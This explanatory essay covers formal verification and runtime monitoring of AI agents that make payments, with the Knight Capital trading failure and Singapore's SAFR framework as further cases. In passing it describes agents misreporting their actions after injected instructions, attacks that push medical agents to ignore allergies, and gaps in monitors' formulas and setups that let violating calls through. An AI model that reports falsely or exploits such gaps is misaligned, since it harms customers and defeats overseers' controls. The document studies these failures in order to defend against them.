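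To verify a plan, the system turns it into conditions for Dafny, a program verifier that uses Z3. For each state s, it builds a formula Σ(s) that describes every combination of values the plan's variables can have on arrival there. The formula comes from the guards on the way and from the tools' contracts. A contract has a precondition on a tool's inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and outputs. Dafny then tries to prove that:

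- Every call meets its tool's precondition P whenever the guard g holds: Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P.
- The plan never gets stuck. Some values must lead to each state, and at least one guard must hold there: Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ.
- Every path obeys the policy. These conditions refer to a log of calls that exists only in the proof. In the flight example, each cancellation in the log needs an earlier check of the same booking with the result "not flown".

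The system rejects plans that return to an earlier state, so every plan has a finite number of paths. Each path still covers every value its guards allow.

### Two transfers in one plan

SOTERIA's contracts mention only a tool's inputs and outputs. To use its method on the running account, we can give the transfer tool the last known balance as an input and have it return the new one. A model might then write this plan for sending x to the landlord and y to the electricity company:

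1. Read the balance B.
2. If x + f ≤ B and y + f ≤ B, continue. Otherwise, stop.
3. Transfer x, which returns the new balance B₁.
4. Transfer y and finish.

The plan checks both amounts, but it checks them against the same 100.00 dollars. At step 4, Dafny has these facts:

x > 0, y > 0, x + f ≤ B, y + f ≤ B, B₁ = B − x − f

It has to derive the transfer's precondition, y + f ≤ B₁, from them, but it can't. For example, if x is 6,000 and y is 5,000, B₁ is 3,800, but the transfer of y requires 5,200.

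Changing the guard in step 2 to x + y + 2f ≤ B repairs the plan. Subtracting x + f from both sides gives y + f ≤ B₁, which is the missing precondition. The plan now rejects the payments of 60.00 and 50.00 before sending any money, and it allows any two positive amounts that total at most 96.00.

The check for getting stuck catches a different mistake, such as the model writing "<" in the guard for continuing and ">" in the guard for stopping. Payments of 60.00 and 36.00 total exactly 100.00 with fees, so neither guard holds and the plan has no next step.

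The proof assumes that the tools behave as their contracts describe. If another agent spends $30.00 after step 1, a plan to send $60.00 to the landlord and $30.00 to the electricity company still passes step 2, but the first transfer returns a balance of $8.00 instead of $38.00. SOTERIA compares every result with the tool's contract and aborts if they don't match, so it stops after paying the landlord and before paying the electricity company. This would not happen if step 2 reserved enough money for both payments.

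### Why the plan still needs a monitor

In the mode that He and colleagues tested, the plan is only guidance, and the model that carries it out can propose any call. If Dafny cannot verify the whole plan, the system uses the best partly verified version. A runtime monitor therefore checks each proposed call against the contracts and the policy, and blocks it if it would break either.

A strict mode allows only the calls in a fully verified plan. This is safer but can block harmless calls, for example if the customer also asks the agent to look up another booking.

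The tests used 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs such as managing files and editing documents. Four models attempted them with SOTERIA, with no guardrail, with an LLM judge, and with two rule-based monitors. SOTERIA's conformance (the share of tasks without a violation) was 100% with every model. The highest figure for any other method on any benchmark was 93%.

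The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed without a violation. Each pair lists the best result among the other four methods, then SOTERIA's.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% / 60.0% | 20.2% / 35.1% | 2.3% / 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% / 62.0% | 38.6% / 45.6% | 2.3% / 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% / 70.0% | 31.6% / 56.1% | 4.7% / 9.3% |
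| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% / 88.0% | 46.5% / 90.4% | 11.6% / 18.6% |

The 100% conformance follows from the design, as LeanGuard's zeros did, because the monitor enforces the same specifications that define a violation. He and colleagues also built the system up one part at a time on the airline tasks, and the results show how little the plan proofs contributed to conformance:

| Version of the system | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Conformance | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Conformance |
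|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without a proof | 13 | 74% | 27 | 54% |
| Plan checked by Dafny | 10 | 80% | 24 | 56% |
| Plan built from smaller, already verified plans | 12 | 80% | 22 | 58% |
| The same, with the monitor | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

With the smaller plans available, GPT-5.4-mini needed a plan 68 times, and in 65 of those cases it produced one that Dafny could verify, though fewer than half of its plans passed at the first attempt. So most of the 12 violations without the monitor probably happened because the model departed from a verified plan.

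Plans seem to help more with finishing the task. In the retail tasks that required a change, Opus 4.6 without a guardrail made the expected change in only 57%. It often looked up everything it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. With a plan that listed the change as the next step, it made the change every time.

The size of the improvement is less certain. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries for planning, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, one of the rule-based monitors, averaged 48.0%. The difference could be due to chance. SOTERIA also cost about four times as much per airline task as GPT-5.4-mini without a guardrail, partly because it makes a new plan each time the customer replies.

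Some specifications are looser than the policy. The one for gift cards requires only that each payment be no larger than the card's balance in some earlier lookup of the customer's profile. After one lookup that shows $100, an agent could charge two $70 bookings to the same card, and both would conform. A second lookup would not prevent this, because the first would still satisfy the rule. Only a check in the booking tool would stop the overspending.

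The compensation rule has a similar gap. The policy grants 100 dollars per passenger for a cancelled flight and 50 for a delayed one, but the formulas accept either amount in both cases. An agent that paid 100 dollars for a delay would count as fully conformant.

### Tools without a contract

A plan proof needs a contract for every tool, and some tools are hard to describe. Sankar and colleagues reviewed contracts for 199 tools to test LeanGuard on DTap, the benchmark of attacks on agents. When the gate couldn't determine what a call would do, it blocked the call.

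This applied to 3,187 of the 24,461 blocked calls (13%) in the non-medical attack runs and 2,310 of 15,291 (15%) in the ordinary runs, so such calls are not a sign of an attack. Across all runs, almost half of these calls were general shell commands, which are typed instructions that can start any program on a computer.

Another 835 were orders to buy or sell shares at the market price. The balance rule can't check such a purchase because x is the number of shares times a price that nobody knows yet. A contract can sometimes use an upper limit on the price instead. An order for 10 shares at no more than 9.50 dollars each costs at most 95.00, or 97.00 with the 2.00 fee, so a balance of 100.00 covers it at any price the order allows. LeanGuard's contracts did not allow for this and also blocked 96 pending orders with a price limit.

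For a shell command, there is no obvious upper limit on what it might do.

### Why a sound checker must reject some safe programs

A contract for "run this command" would have to describe the behaviour of an arbitrary program. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a general method for this. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

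The account shows why. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether a program will ever overdraw it. Take any program Q that doesn't touch the account, and write a new program:

1. Run Q.
2. When Q finishes, send 99.00 dollars without checking the balance.

This program overdraws the account if and only if Q finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so the checker can't exist.

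A sound checker that always gives an answer must reject some safe programs, since otherwise it would be the impossible checker. For example, it could accept only programs that test x + f ≤ B immediately before each transfer. This would be sound if nothing else could change the balance, but it would reject a program that tests once for 50.00 dollars and then makes two transfers of 1.00 dollar each. As an extreme case, LeanGuard blocks all general shell commands, even harmless ones.

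Real computers have limited memory, so a checker could in principle go through every state. This is impractical, because one gigabyte of memory has about 2^8,000,000,000 possible states.

Rice's theorem is about predicting what a program will do, whereas a gate on the transfer tool only checks requests as they arrive. If Q never finishes, no request arrives. If Q finishes, the gate compares 10,100 with 10,000 and refuses the transfer.

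### Multiplying unknown numbers

Proofs about the gate's rules can also run into a limit, depending on the arithmetic. In 1929, Mojżesz Presburger found a method that decides every statement about whole numbers that uses only addition, comparison and logic. Multiplying by a fixed number is also allowed, because 3x is just x + x + x. Every condition in the two-transfer plan is of this kind. So is a fee of 1.5%, rounded up to a whole cent:

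15x ≤ 1,000f < 15x + 1,000

Rules that multiply unknowns by each other are harder to check. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Even a short equation can be hard to solve. Mathematicians searched for decades for whole numbers that satisfy x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 before Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three in 2019, each with 17 digits. A team that tested the rule "x³ + y³ + z³ is never 42" on random numbers would almost certainly have found no violation, but the rule is false.

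If an agent can make n equal payments of x from the account, the condition becomes n(x + f) ≤ B, which multiplies unknowns together. A person can easily reason about this formula, but no solver can settle every formula of this type. If the bank allows at most 12 payments, the developer can replace the formula with 12 separate conditions, such as 3x + 3f ≤ B for n = 3. Someone can also write the proof by hand in Lean, which only has to check it.

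The gate does not have this difficulty when it runs, because it works with actual numbers. For three payments of 20.00 dollars, it multiplies 2,200 by 3 and compares 6,600 with the balance.

### A small interface for money

Within these limits, a system can still allow actions that nobody has listed in advance. The agent may write and run any program, but it can move money only through a small interface that the proof covers. For example, the agent might write a script that reads 500 invoices and pays them in an order that depends on their text. The script itself needs no proof, because each payment reaches the bank through the interface, as transfer(account, amount).

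An effect is a change to the state that the interface allows, with some arguments a, such as an amount. Let Inv be the invariant and Preₑ the precondition of effect e. The developer proves that the starting state satisfies Inv, and that:

for every effect e, state s and arguments a: if Inv(s) and Preₑ(s, a), then Inv(e(s, a))

By induction, the invariant then holds after any sequence of effects. The proof covers every effect and every amount, but it doesn't mention the programs that request them. For the running account, the interface might have four effects:

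| Effect | Condition | New balance | Keeps B ≥ 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of x | x > 0 and x + f ≤ B | B − x − f | Yes |
| Deposit of d | d > 0 | B + d | Yes |
| Monthly charge of m, limited to the balance | m > 0 | B − min(m, B) | Yes |
| Reversal of an earlier deposit of d | None, because the bank can't refuse it | B − d | No |

The proof fails when a deposit is reversed. If 40.00 of the 100.00 dollars came from a cheque that bounces after the customer sends 90.00, the balance falls to −32.00. The bank can prevent this by leaving a deposit out of B until it is final. Trying to prove the general statement reveals this problem, whereas testing the transfer tool alone would not.

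The guarantee for open-ended actions has five requirements:

- Complete mediation. The agent's programs must have no other route to the money, such as the bank's password, and no way to change the gate. This is hard to arrange when an agent controls a computer. Sankar and colleagues left out 100 of DTap's file-system cases because the agent would have run with an administrator's access.
- A contract for each effect. If the exact effect is unknown, the contract can give an upper limit, like the limit price on the shares. If there is no limit, the gate has to refuse.
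- An invariant that every effect preserves. Adding a new effect to the interface means proving one more case, however many programs will use it.
- Constraints that a solver can decide, or a proof from someone else that a proof assistant can check.
- Trusted facts. The balance, the fee and the customer's approval must come from records that the agent's programs can't alter.

*Agenra* (2026) illustrates the last requirement. Its gate, written in Lean, accepts each approval only once, as LeanGuard does. But the gate checks only that an approval exists, not whether the reviewer was right to give it. It also relies on Python code to pass each call to Lean, and nobody has proved that code correct.

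A proof can also avoid listing calls by describing each one with a fixed, finite set of facts. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), these facts include whether the task allows the tool and where each argument came from. Before deployment, Z3 searches every combination of their values for one where the policy's decision would break a required safety property. Twenty yes-or-no facts would give about a million combinations, however many different calls the agent could make.

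A language model fills in some of ActGov's records, including where an argument came from. If the model records an attacker's account number as supplied by the user, the verified policy may allow the payment.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even with complete mediation and correct facts, a gate can't enforce every rule. In 2000, Fred Schneider of Cornell University worked out the limits for monitors that watch a program run and can only stop it. A rule P must pass judgement on each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs. It must also have this property:

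if a run σ breaks P, then σ has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back within P

A monitor that can only stop the agent can enforce "The balance never goes below zero", because an overdraft breaks the rule at a definite moment and later deposits don't undo that. It can't enforce "The agent eventually pays every invoice", because however long the agent has delayed, it could still pay later, so there is never a moment when the monitor should stop it. With a deadline, the breach happens at a definite moment, but the monitor still can't prevent it, because the deadline passes even if the agent is stopped.

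Toolathlon similarly requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor can't enforce this rule by blocking the write. SOTERIA proves that every path through the plan includes the later read, and checks at the end of the task that the read happened. A monitor that can take actions itself, without waiting for the agent, can enforce more rules than one that can only block.

Rules about secrets fail Schneider's other condition. An email reveals a secret if it would have been different had the secret been different, so checking for this means comparing two runs. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce. Its system, FORGE, records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action. It blocks an email to an outsider if both untrusted text and sensitive data may have influenced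 the email, even if the email reveals no secret.

FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from known ones. For example, an event is tainted if it depends on a tainted event, so the label spreads through any number of steps. Datalog always finishes on a finite database, and with FORGE's restrictions on negation, it gives a single answer. Palumbo and colleagues report that on the AgentDojo benchmark, FORGE gives about the same protection as an existing method that tracks information flow, and agents complete many more tasks.

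Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false, so a missing balance can let a bad transfer through, as it could with the "while" rules in NOMOS. FORGE also supports the safer style, in which the policy allows only transfers that the balance covers and denies everything else.

The guarantee also doesn't cover policies that allow actions that could compromise FORGE itself. For example, a general shell command might edit the policy file, which is another reason to keep the gate out of the agent's reach.

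### Programs that carry their own proof

A monitor can't guarantee in advance that a script will pay both the landlord and the electricity company, but a proof about the script could show that the money will cover both. Rice's theorem means no checker can find such proofs for every safe program, though the program's author can supply a proof.

George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea, proof-carrying code, at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It works as follows:

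1. The computer that will run the program publishes its safety rule.
2. The author sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The receiving computer works out from the program itself what the proof has to establish.
4. It checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

The receiver doesn't have to trust the author. If an attacker changes the program, either the proof no longer matches it and the receiver rejects the program, or the proof still matches and the changed program also obeys the rule. One early use was in small programs that filter network traffic inside an operating system, where a valid proof made runtime checks unnecessary.

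Suppose a language model writes a script that pays three invoices of $20.00, $30.00 and $40.00 from an account holding $100.00. The total with fees is $96.00, and the model could also supply a proof that the script never spends more than the balance. The Lean-Agent Protocol, the proposed gate for trading agents, likewise requires a proof for each trade.

The proof would cover only the balance at the time of checking, so the bank would have to reserve the 96.00 dollars or keep its gate. The gate is simpler and also covers scripts without a proof. The proof is more useful when a refusal halfway through a script would do damage.

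### Checking a call while the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes Agent-C, which checks a call even earlier, while the model is generating it. Agent-C reads the unfinished call, looks up any state it needs, and uses an SMT solver to check whether adding the call to the history would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C goes back and samples again, with a penalty on the rejected text, until it finds a permitted call or reaches a retry limit.

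With open models, Agent-C can replace a single argument. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so for their models Agent-C has to sample the call again at a coarser level.

On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed while following the policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

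Sampling again could be risky for payments. If Agent-C rejects a transfer of $99.00, the next most likely call that it permits might be a transfer of $98.00, which the customer never asked for. An ordinary gate would refuse the original call and let the agent ask the customer.

As with SOTERIA, the conformance figure depends on the formulas. A shop's policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Agent-C's formula allows a refund if the method matches the original or its name contains "gift_card". The developers call this a faithful translation, but it doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer. If the refund tool doesn't check this either, an attacker could name someone else's card.

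### Guarantees about the wider world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend such guarantees to AI systems in general. Their 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known researchers. A "guaranteed safe" system in their sense has three parts:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
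- A safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects.
- A verifier, which provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification in that world model.

For the running account, the equation B′ = B − x − f is the world model, B ≥ 0 is the specification, and Z3 or Lean is the verifier.

The guarantee can be a proof that nothing goes wrong, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation. "Guaranteed" therefore covers claims of very different strength.

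Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in powerful systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

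The definition requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, but no verifier can prove that it does, because any effect missing from the model is also missing from the proof. If the bank's model omits bounced cheques, the proof that B ≥ 0 can succeed even though a bounced cheque could leave the account overdrawn. The comparison with bridges is also imperfect, because a bank faces thieves who search for whatever its model leaves out, and a bridge over a river has no such adversary.

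Dalrymple and colleagues propose overestimating the possible effects where feasible, and using several world models when it's unclear which is right. Overestimating works for the bounced cheque if the bank holds each deposit for a few days. But if the model has to treat any deposit as reversible at any time, customers can never spend the money they pay in. The proofs about small networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* failed in a similar way, because worst-case allowances for error made the guarantee useless.

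Tests depend on assumptions too, in particular that later inputs will resemble the test inputs. The assumptions in a world model are at least written down, so software can compare them with what happens. SOTERIA, for example, compares a tool's result with the tool's contract. It can stop the next payment after a mismatch, although the unexpected effect has already happened.

A separate objection is that some specifications are hard to write formally. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of requiring that an AI system never take an action that may plausibly harm a person. They accept that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to define formally. They point to theoretical proposals, and suggest defining harm for particular settings or using several specifications at once. Definitions for particular settings look more promising, but they can still be wrong. People spent hours translating and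 checking airline and shop policies of a few pages, and the formulas still allowed the wrong compensation and refunds to unverified gift cards. A definition of harm for all situations would be much harder to check, because there would be no short policy to compare it with.

### Why text has no such interface

The small interface works for money because the state is a number and each effect changes it in a known way. A message to a customer also passes through a tool, so a gate can control who receives it and when. But any harm depends on what the message means and what the customer does next, and the bank's records contain neither.

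In LeanGuard's tests on DTap, some of the customer-service and travel attacks counted as successful purely because of what the agent wrote, and the gate reduced their success rate only from 41.0% to 30.2%. In the medical tests, direct attacks that needed a tool call, such as those aimed at ordering excessive tests, stopped working completely. But direct attacks aimed at making the agent ignore a patient's allergy, which can succeed through the reply alone, still worked 26.4% of the time.

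If software inserts the balance from the bank's records into a fixed sentence in the message, the agent can't misstate the balance in that sentence. AWS's Automated Reasoning service goes further by comparing an answer with formal rules, but it covers only what its variables describe. Neither method protects a customer if the agent falsely adds that the landlord has a new account number. The customer may then approve a transfer of 60.00 dollars to a thief, and the gate will allow it because the approval is real and the balance covers the amount.

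## Knight Capital and the limits that a balance rule does not express

The payment to the thief passes the gate because the rule covers only the balance. A limit on money can also fail because the software that sends the money never checks it. This happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Knight lost more than 460 million dollars on unintended trades. No language model was involved, and the missing check was simple arithmetic.

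### 212 orders and four million trades

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm and sent smaller "child" orders to the markets to fill them. A router must not trade more shares than the parent order asks for. If q is the size of the parent order, e the number of shares already traded or on order, and c the size of the next child order, the rule is

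e + c ≤ q

This has the same form as x + f ≤ B. An old part of the router called Power Peg had once enforced a version of it, by counting the shares traded and stopping when the parent order was full. The count stopped working long before anyone noticed:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the count to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg behaved as if e were always zero.
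3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work.
5. On 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which went on sending child orders after the parent orders were full.

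Another part of Knight's system did record that the parent orders were full, but it didn't pass this on to the router.

While processing 212 parent orders, the router made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, for 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It averaged nearly 19,000 trades per parent order and nearly 1,500 per second. The SEC's press release (2013) reports more than 4 million orders, whereas the settlement order reports 4 million executed trades and only "millions" of orders. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

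Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse, because those servers still contained Power Peg and the flag now started it there too.

The new code processed its orders correctly. With a correct proof that this code never overfills an order, Knight would still have lost the money, because the eighth server was running a different program.

### The limits that Knight had

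Knight did have limits and checks, but none of them could stop these orders:

| Control | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks for erroneous orders in the systems that fed the router | They came before the router, and the error arose inside it |
| A cap on the price of an order, at 9.5% from the best market price | It didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, such as the 212 |
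| Position limits for some trading groups | They left out orders that Knight had sent but not yet traded |
| A limit of $2 million on the "33 Account", which collected trades that matched no open order | No software blocked orders when the account went over the limit |
| PMON, the main risk monitor | It showed positions only after the trades, with no automatic alerts, and didn't display the limits |
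| Automatic shutdown after losses | It covered only certain strategies of one trading group |

If enforced, the 2 million dollar limit on the 33 Account would have been low enough to prevent most of the loss. Knight's unwanted positions reached 6.65 billion dollars, counting both purchases and sales, so they grew by an average of about 2.5 million dollars a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit within the first second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, and the same percentage loss on 2 million dollars would have been about 140,000 dollars.

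Senior staff noticed a large position building up in the account when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account held positions from several sources. An internal system had also sent a group of employees 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

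The position limits did not count outstanding orders, so they had the same flaw as the checks made by the two agents, which each compared a transfer of 70 dollars with a balance of 100.

In its order, the SEC suggests comparing the orders that leave the router with those that enter it. The test e + c ≤ q would then run at the last point before the market, and it would work whichever code had produced the child order. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls a year earlier, but they mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that each worked as intended. They didn't ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so they missed that mediation was incomplete.

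An earlier accident at Knight involved a different weakness. In October 2011, a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise, quoted prices from it on the Monday, and lost nearly 7.5 million dollars. Knight added safeguards to that system but still had no way to test whether its other systems were relying on out-of-date data, which would make even a correct comparison unreliable.

### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

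Knight paid a penalty of 12 million dollars for breaking Rule 15c3-5, in the SEC's first case under it. The rule dates from November 2010, when the regulator published the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) includes three requirements that bear on the balance rule:

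- **Thresholds set in advance.** The broker needs controls that reject an order if it "would exceed" a credit or capital threshold. The thresholds apply to the total for each customer and for the broker itself.
- **Erroneous orders.** The controls must reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, whether singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.
- **Control by the broker.** The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may delegate some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but it can't delegate the financial limits.

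The phrase "would exceed" means that the broker has to test each order before sending it. If E is the current exposure, including outstanding orders, v the value of the new order and L the threshold, the test is E + v ≤ L. PMON could not do this because it monitored positions only after orders had executed.

The rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to do all this, but it doesn't require a proof. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. A proof alone would therefore not be enough, even for the Lean-Agent Protocol, which claims to satisfy the rule. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no second technician to check the installation and no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and a theorem about E + v ≤ L doesn't address either problem.

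The standard's weakness is that people can disagree about what is reasonable. Knight's staff had concluded that its controls satisfied the rule. A proof would at least have required them to write down which orders the limit applied to.

### Wrong transfers that the balance covers

An enforced limit may also be the wrong one for the mistake. Each of these errors satisfies the balance rule for the running account:

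| What the customer wanted | What the agent does | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 60.00 to the landlord | Sends 60.00 to a stranger | 38.00 |
| 9.50 to a shop | Sends 95.00 to the shop | 3.00 |
| 0.49 to a charity | Sends 49 payments of 0.01 to the charity | 1.51 |

In the last case, the charity receives the right amount and the bank collects $98.00 in fees. Conservation holds in all three cases because every cent that leaves the account arrives somewhere.

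### A cap per transfer and a cap per day

Suppose a company's account holds $20,000, and the bank adds a cap of $1,000 on each transfer. The cap stops a single payment of $10,000 but not ten payments of $1,000. A cap on the size of each order probably wouldn't have helped Knight much either, since its trades that morning averaged about 100 shares.

To limit the total, the software has to remember what it has already sent. Let T be the sum of today's transfers and L the daily cap. The precondition becomes

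x > 0, x + f ≤ B and T + x ≤ L

and each transfer changes T to T′ = T + x. The invariant is T ≤ L, and the same induction as for the balance proves it, since T starts the day at zero. So the agent can send no more than L in a day, however it divides the money. The state now includes T as well as B, and as with reservations, the software has to check T and add to it in one step.

The cap's wording matters too. If T returns to zero at midnight and L is 1,000, an agent can send 1,000 at 23:59 and another 1,000 at 00:01. A rolling cap prevents this. It allows a transfer of x at time t only if

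x + (the sum of all transfers in the 24 hours before t) ≤ L

This limits the total in every 24-hour period, whenever the period starts. When the software checked the last transfer in any such period, it added up all the transfers in the previous 24 hours, which include all the others in the period. If the total had been more than L, the software would have refused the last transfer. The software has to keep a longer record for this, with the time and amount of each recent transfer instead of just one sum.

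Such limits are already in commercial use. Ripple's documentation for its wallet service Palisade describes one limit on each transaction and another on the total amount in a sliding time window.

The developer also has to decide what counts towards the total. If T includes only the amounts, a daily cap of 20.00 dollars would not stop the 49 one-cent payments, which come to 0.49. If T also includes the fees, the cap stops the tenth payment, since ten payments of 2.01 come to 20.10. A cap on each account would let a customer with ten accounts transfer up to ten times the cap, which is a good reason for Rule 15c3-5 to set its thresholds on each customer's total.

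Caps limit the loss from errors but don't prevent them. An agent that always pays the wrong person can lose up to L every day until someone notices. A tighter cap reduces the loss but blocks more valid payments. For example, a cap of 50.00 per transfer would catch the 95.00 payment to the shop but also block the 60.00 rent.

### Errors that no numerical limit catches

A gate that bases its decision only on amounts, times and balances has to give the same answer for two transfers that differ only in recipient. Whatever its cap, if it would let a customer's agent send 60.00 dollars to the landlord, it would also let the agent send 60.00 dollars to a thief at the same moment and from the same account.

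The gate needs facts other than the balance to tell correct payments from wrong ones. A list of approved recipients would stop a payment to a thief, and code can check it as easily as a balance. It wouldn't stop the agent from paying the landlord's rent to the electricity company if both are on the list. Matching the amount and the recipient to an invoice would catch that, as well as a misplaced decimal. But the check then relies on the invoice being genuine, so a payment that matches a forged invoice would get through.

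The Straits Times' *Pay for goods or bills with an AI agent?* warns that customers may give their agents bad instructions and end up with too many items, the wrong items or a payment to the wrong merchant. If the instruction itself is wrong, a payment that follows it will still pass a check that the two match.

### Singapore's checkpoint outside the agent

In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework for AI agents that make payments and trades. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa. In its announcement, reprinted in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), MAS gives as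 one reason that agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene. Knight's staff had the same difficulty with their router.

Unlike Rule 15c3-5, SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

The framework puts a checkpoint between each decision by an agent and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes its parts. For a transfer of 99.00 dollars from the running account, they would work like this:

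1. A record called the governance envelope states what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence.
2. The checkpoint verifies the agent's identity against a register.
3. It retrieves the rules that apply from the bank's own rulebook. Here these would include x + f ≤ B.
4. A "disposition engine" tests the transfer against the rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. Here it should deny the transfer.
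5. A log that nobody can alter unnoticed records the decision.

With "observe", the system lets the action go ahead and flags it for monitoring, according to Fintech News Singapore. That may be sensible for an unusual payment that the balance covers. Using it for a hard limit would repeat Knight's arrangement, in which the trades went through and a person had to notice the position afterwards.

Fintech News Singapore also describes two ways to install the checkpoint. The agent can produce the record itself before each action, or a gateway can intercept the agent's calls to other systems. The gateway is safer for the balance rule if every transfer must pass through it, because it doesn't depend on the agent to submit its own transfers for checking.

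The evidence in the envelope may also be false. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, reports that the white paper warns that an attacker's hidden instructions could lead an agent to submit a consistent but false account of what it has done. Boksic's company gains from this warning because it sells software that records an agent's calls independently, but the problem is real. The bank should take B and T from its own ledger and never from the envelope. Boksic also reports that SAFR treats exposure limits as deterministic controls, whereas checks on the quality of an agent's evidence are often probabilistic. The proofs above could apply to exposure limits, but the evidence checks need measured error rates.

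MAS has since moved towards trials. At a conference on 9 October 2026, its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, discussed the controls that agents need. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS has released an open-source version of SAFR for companies to experiment with. In November, Chia announced a test environment in which agents will manage companies' cash. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* reports that each company will set its agent's mandate, but the banks will set the controls and the terms on which they accept each instruction. This resembles the American requirement that brokers keep control of their own limits.

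Chia also advised customers not to give agents their bank passwords. An agent with a password can make payments as if it were the customer, so the bank can't apply separate limits to it. In The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, he asks who is responsible when an agent makes a wrong payment or goes beyond its instructions. A numerical limit can cap the amount in dispute but doesn't determine who has to repay it.
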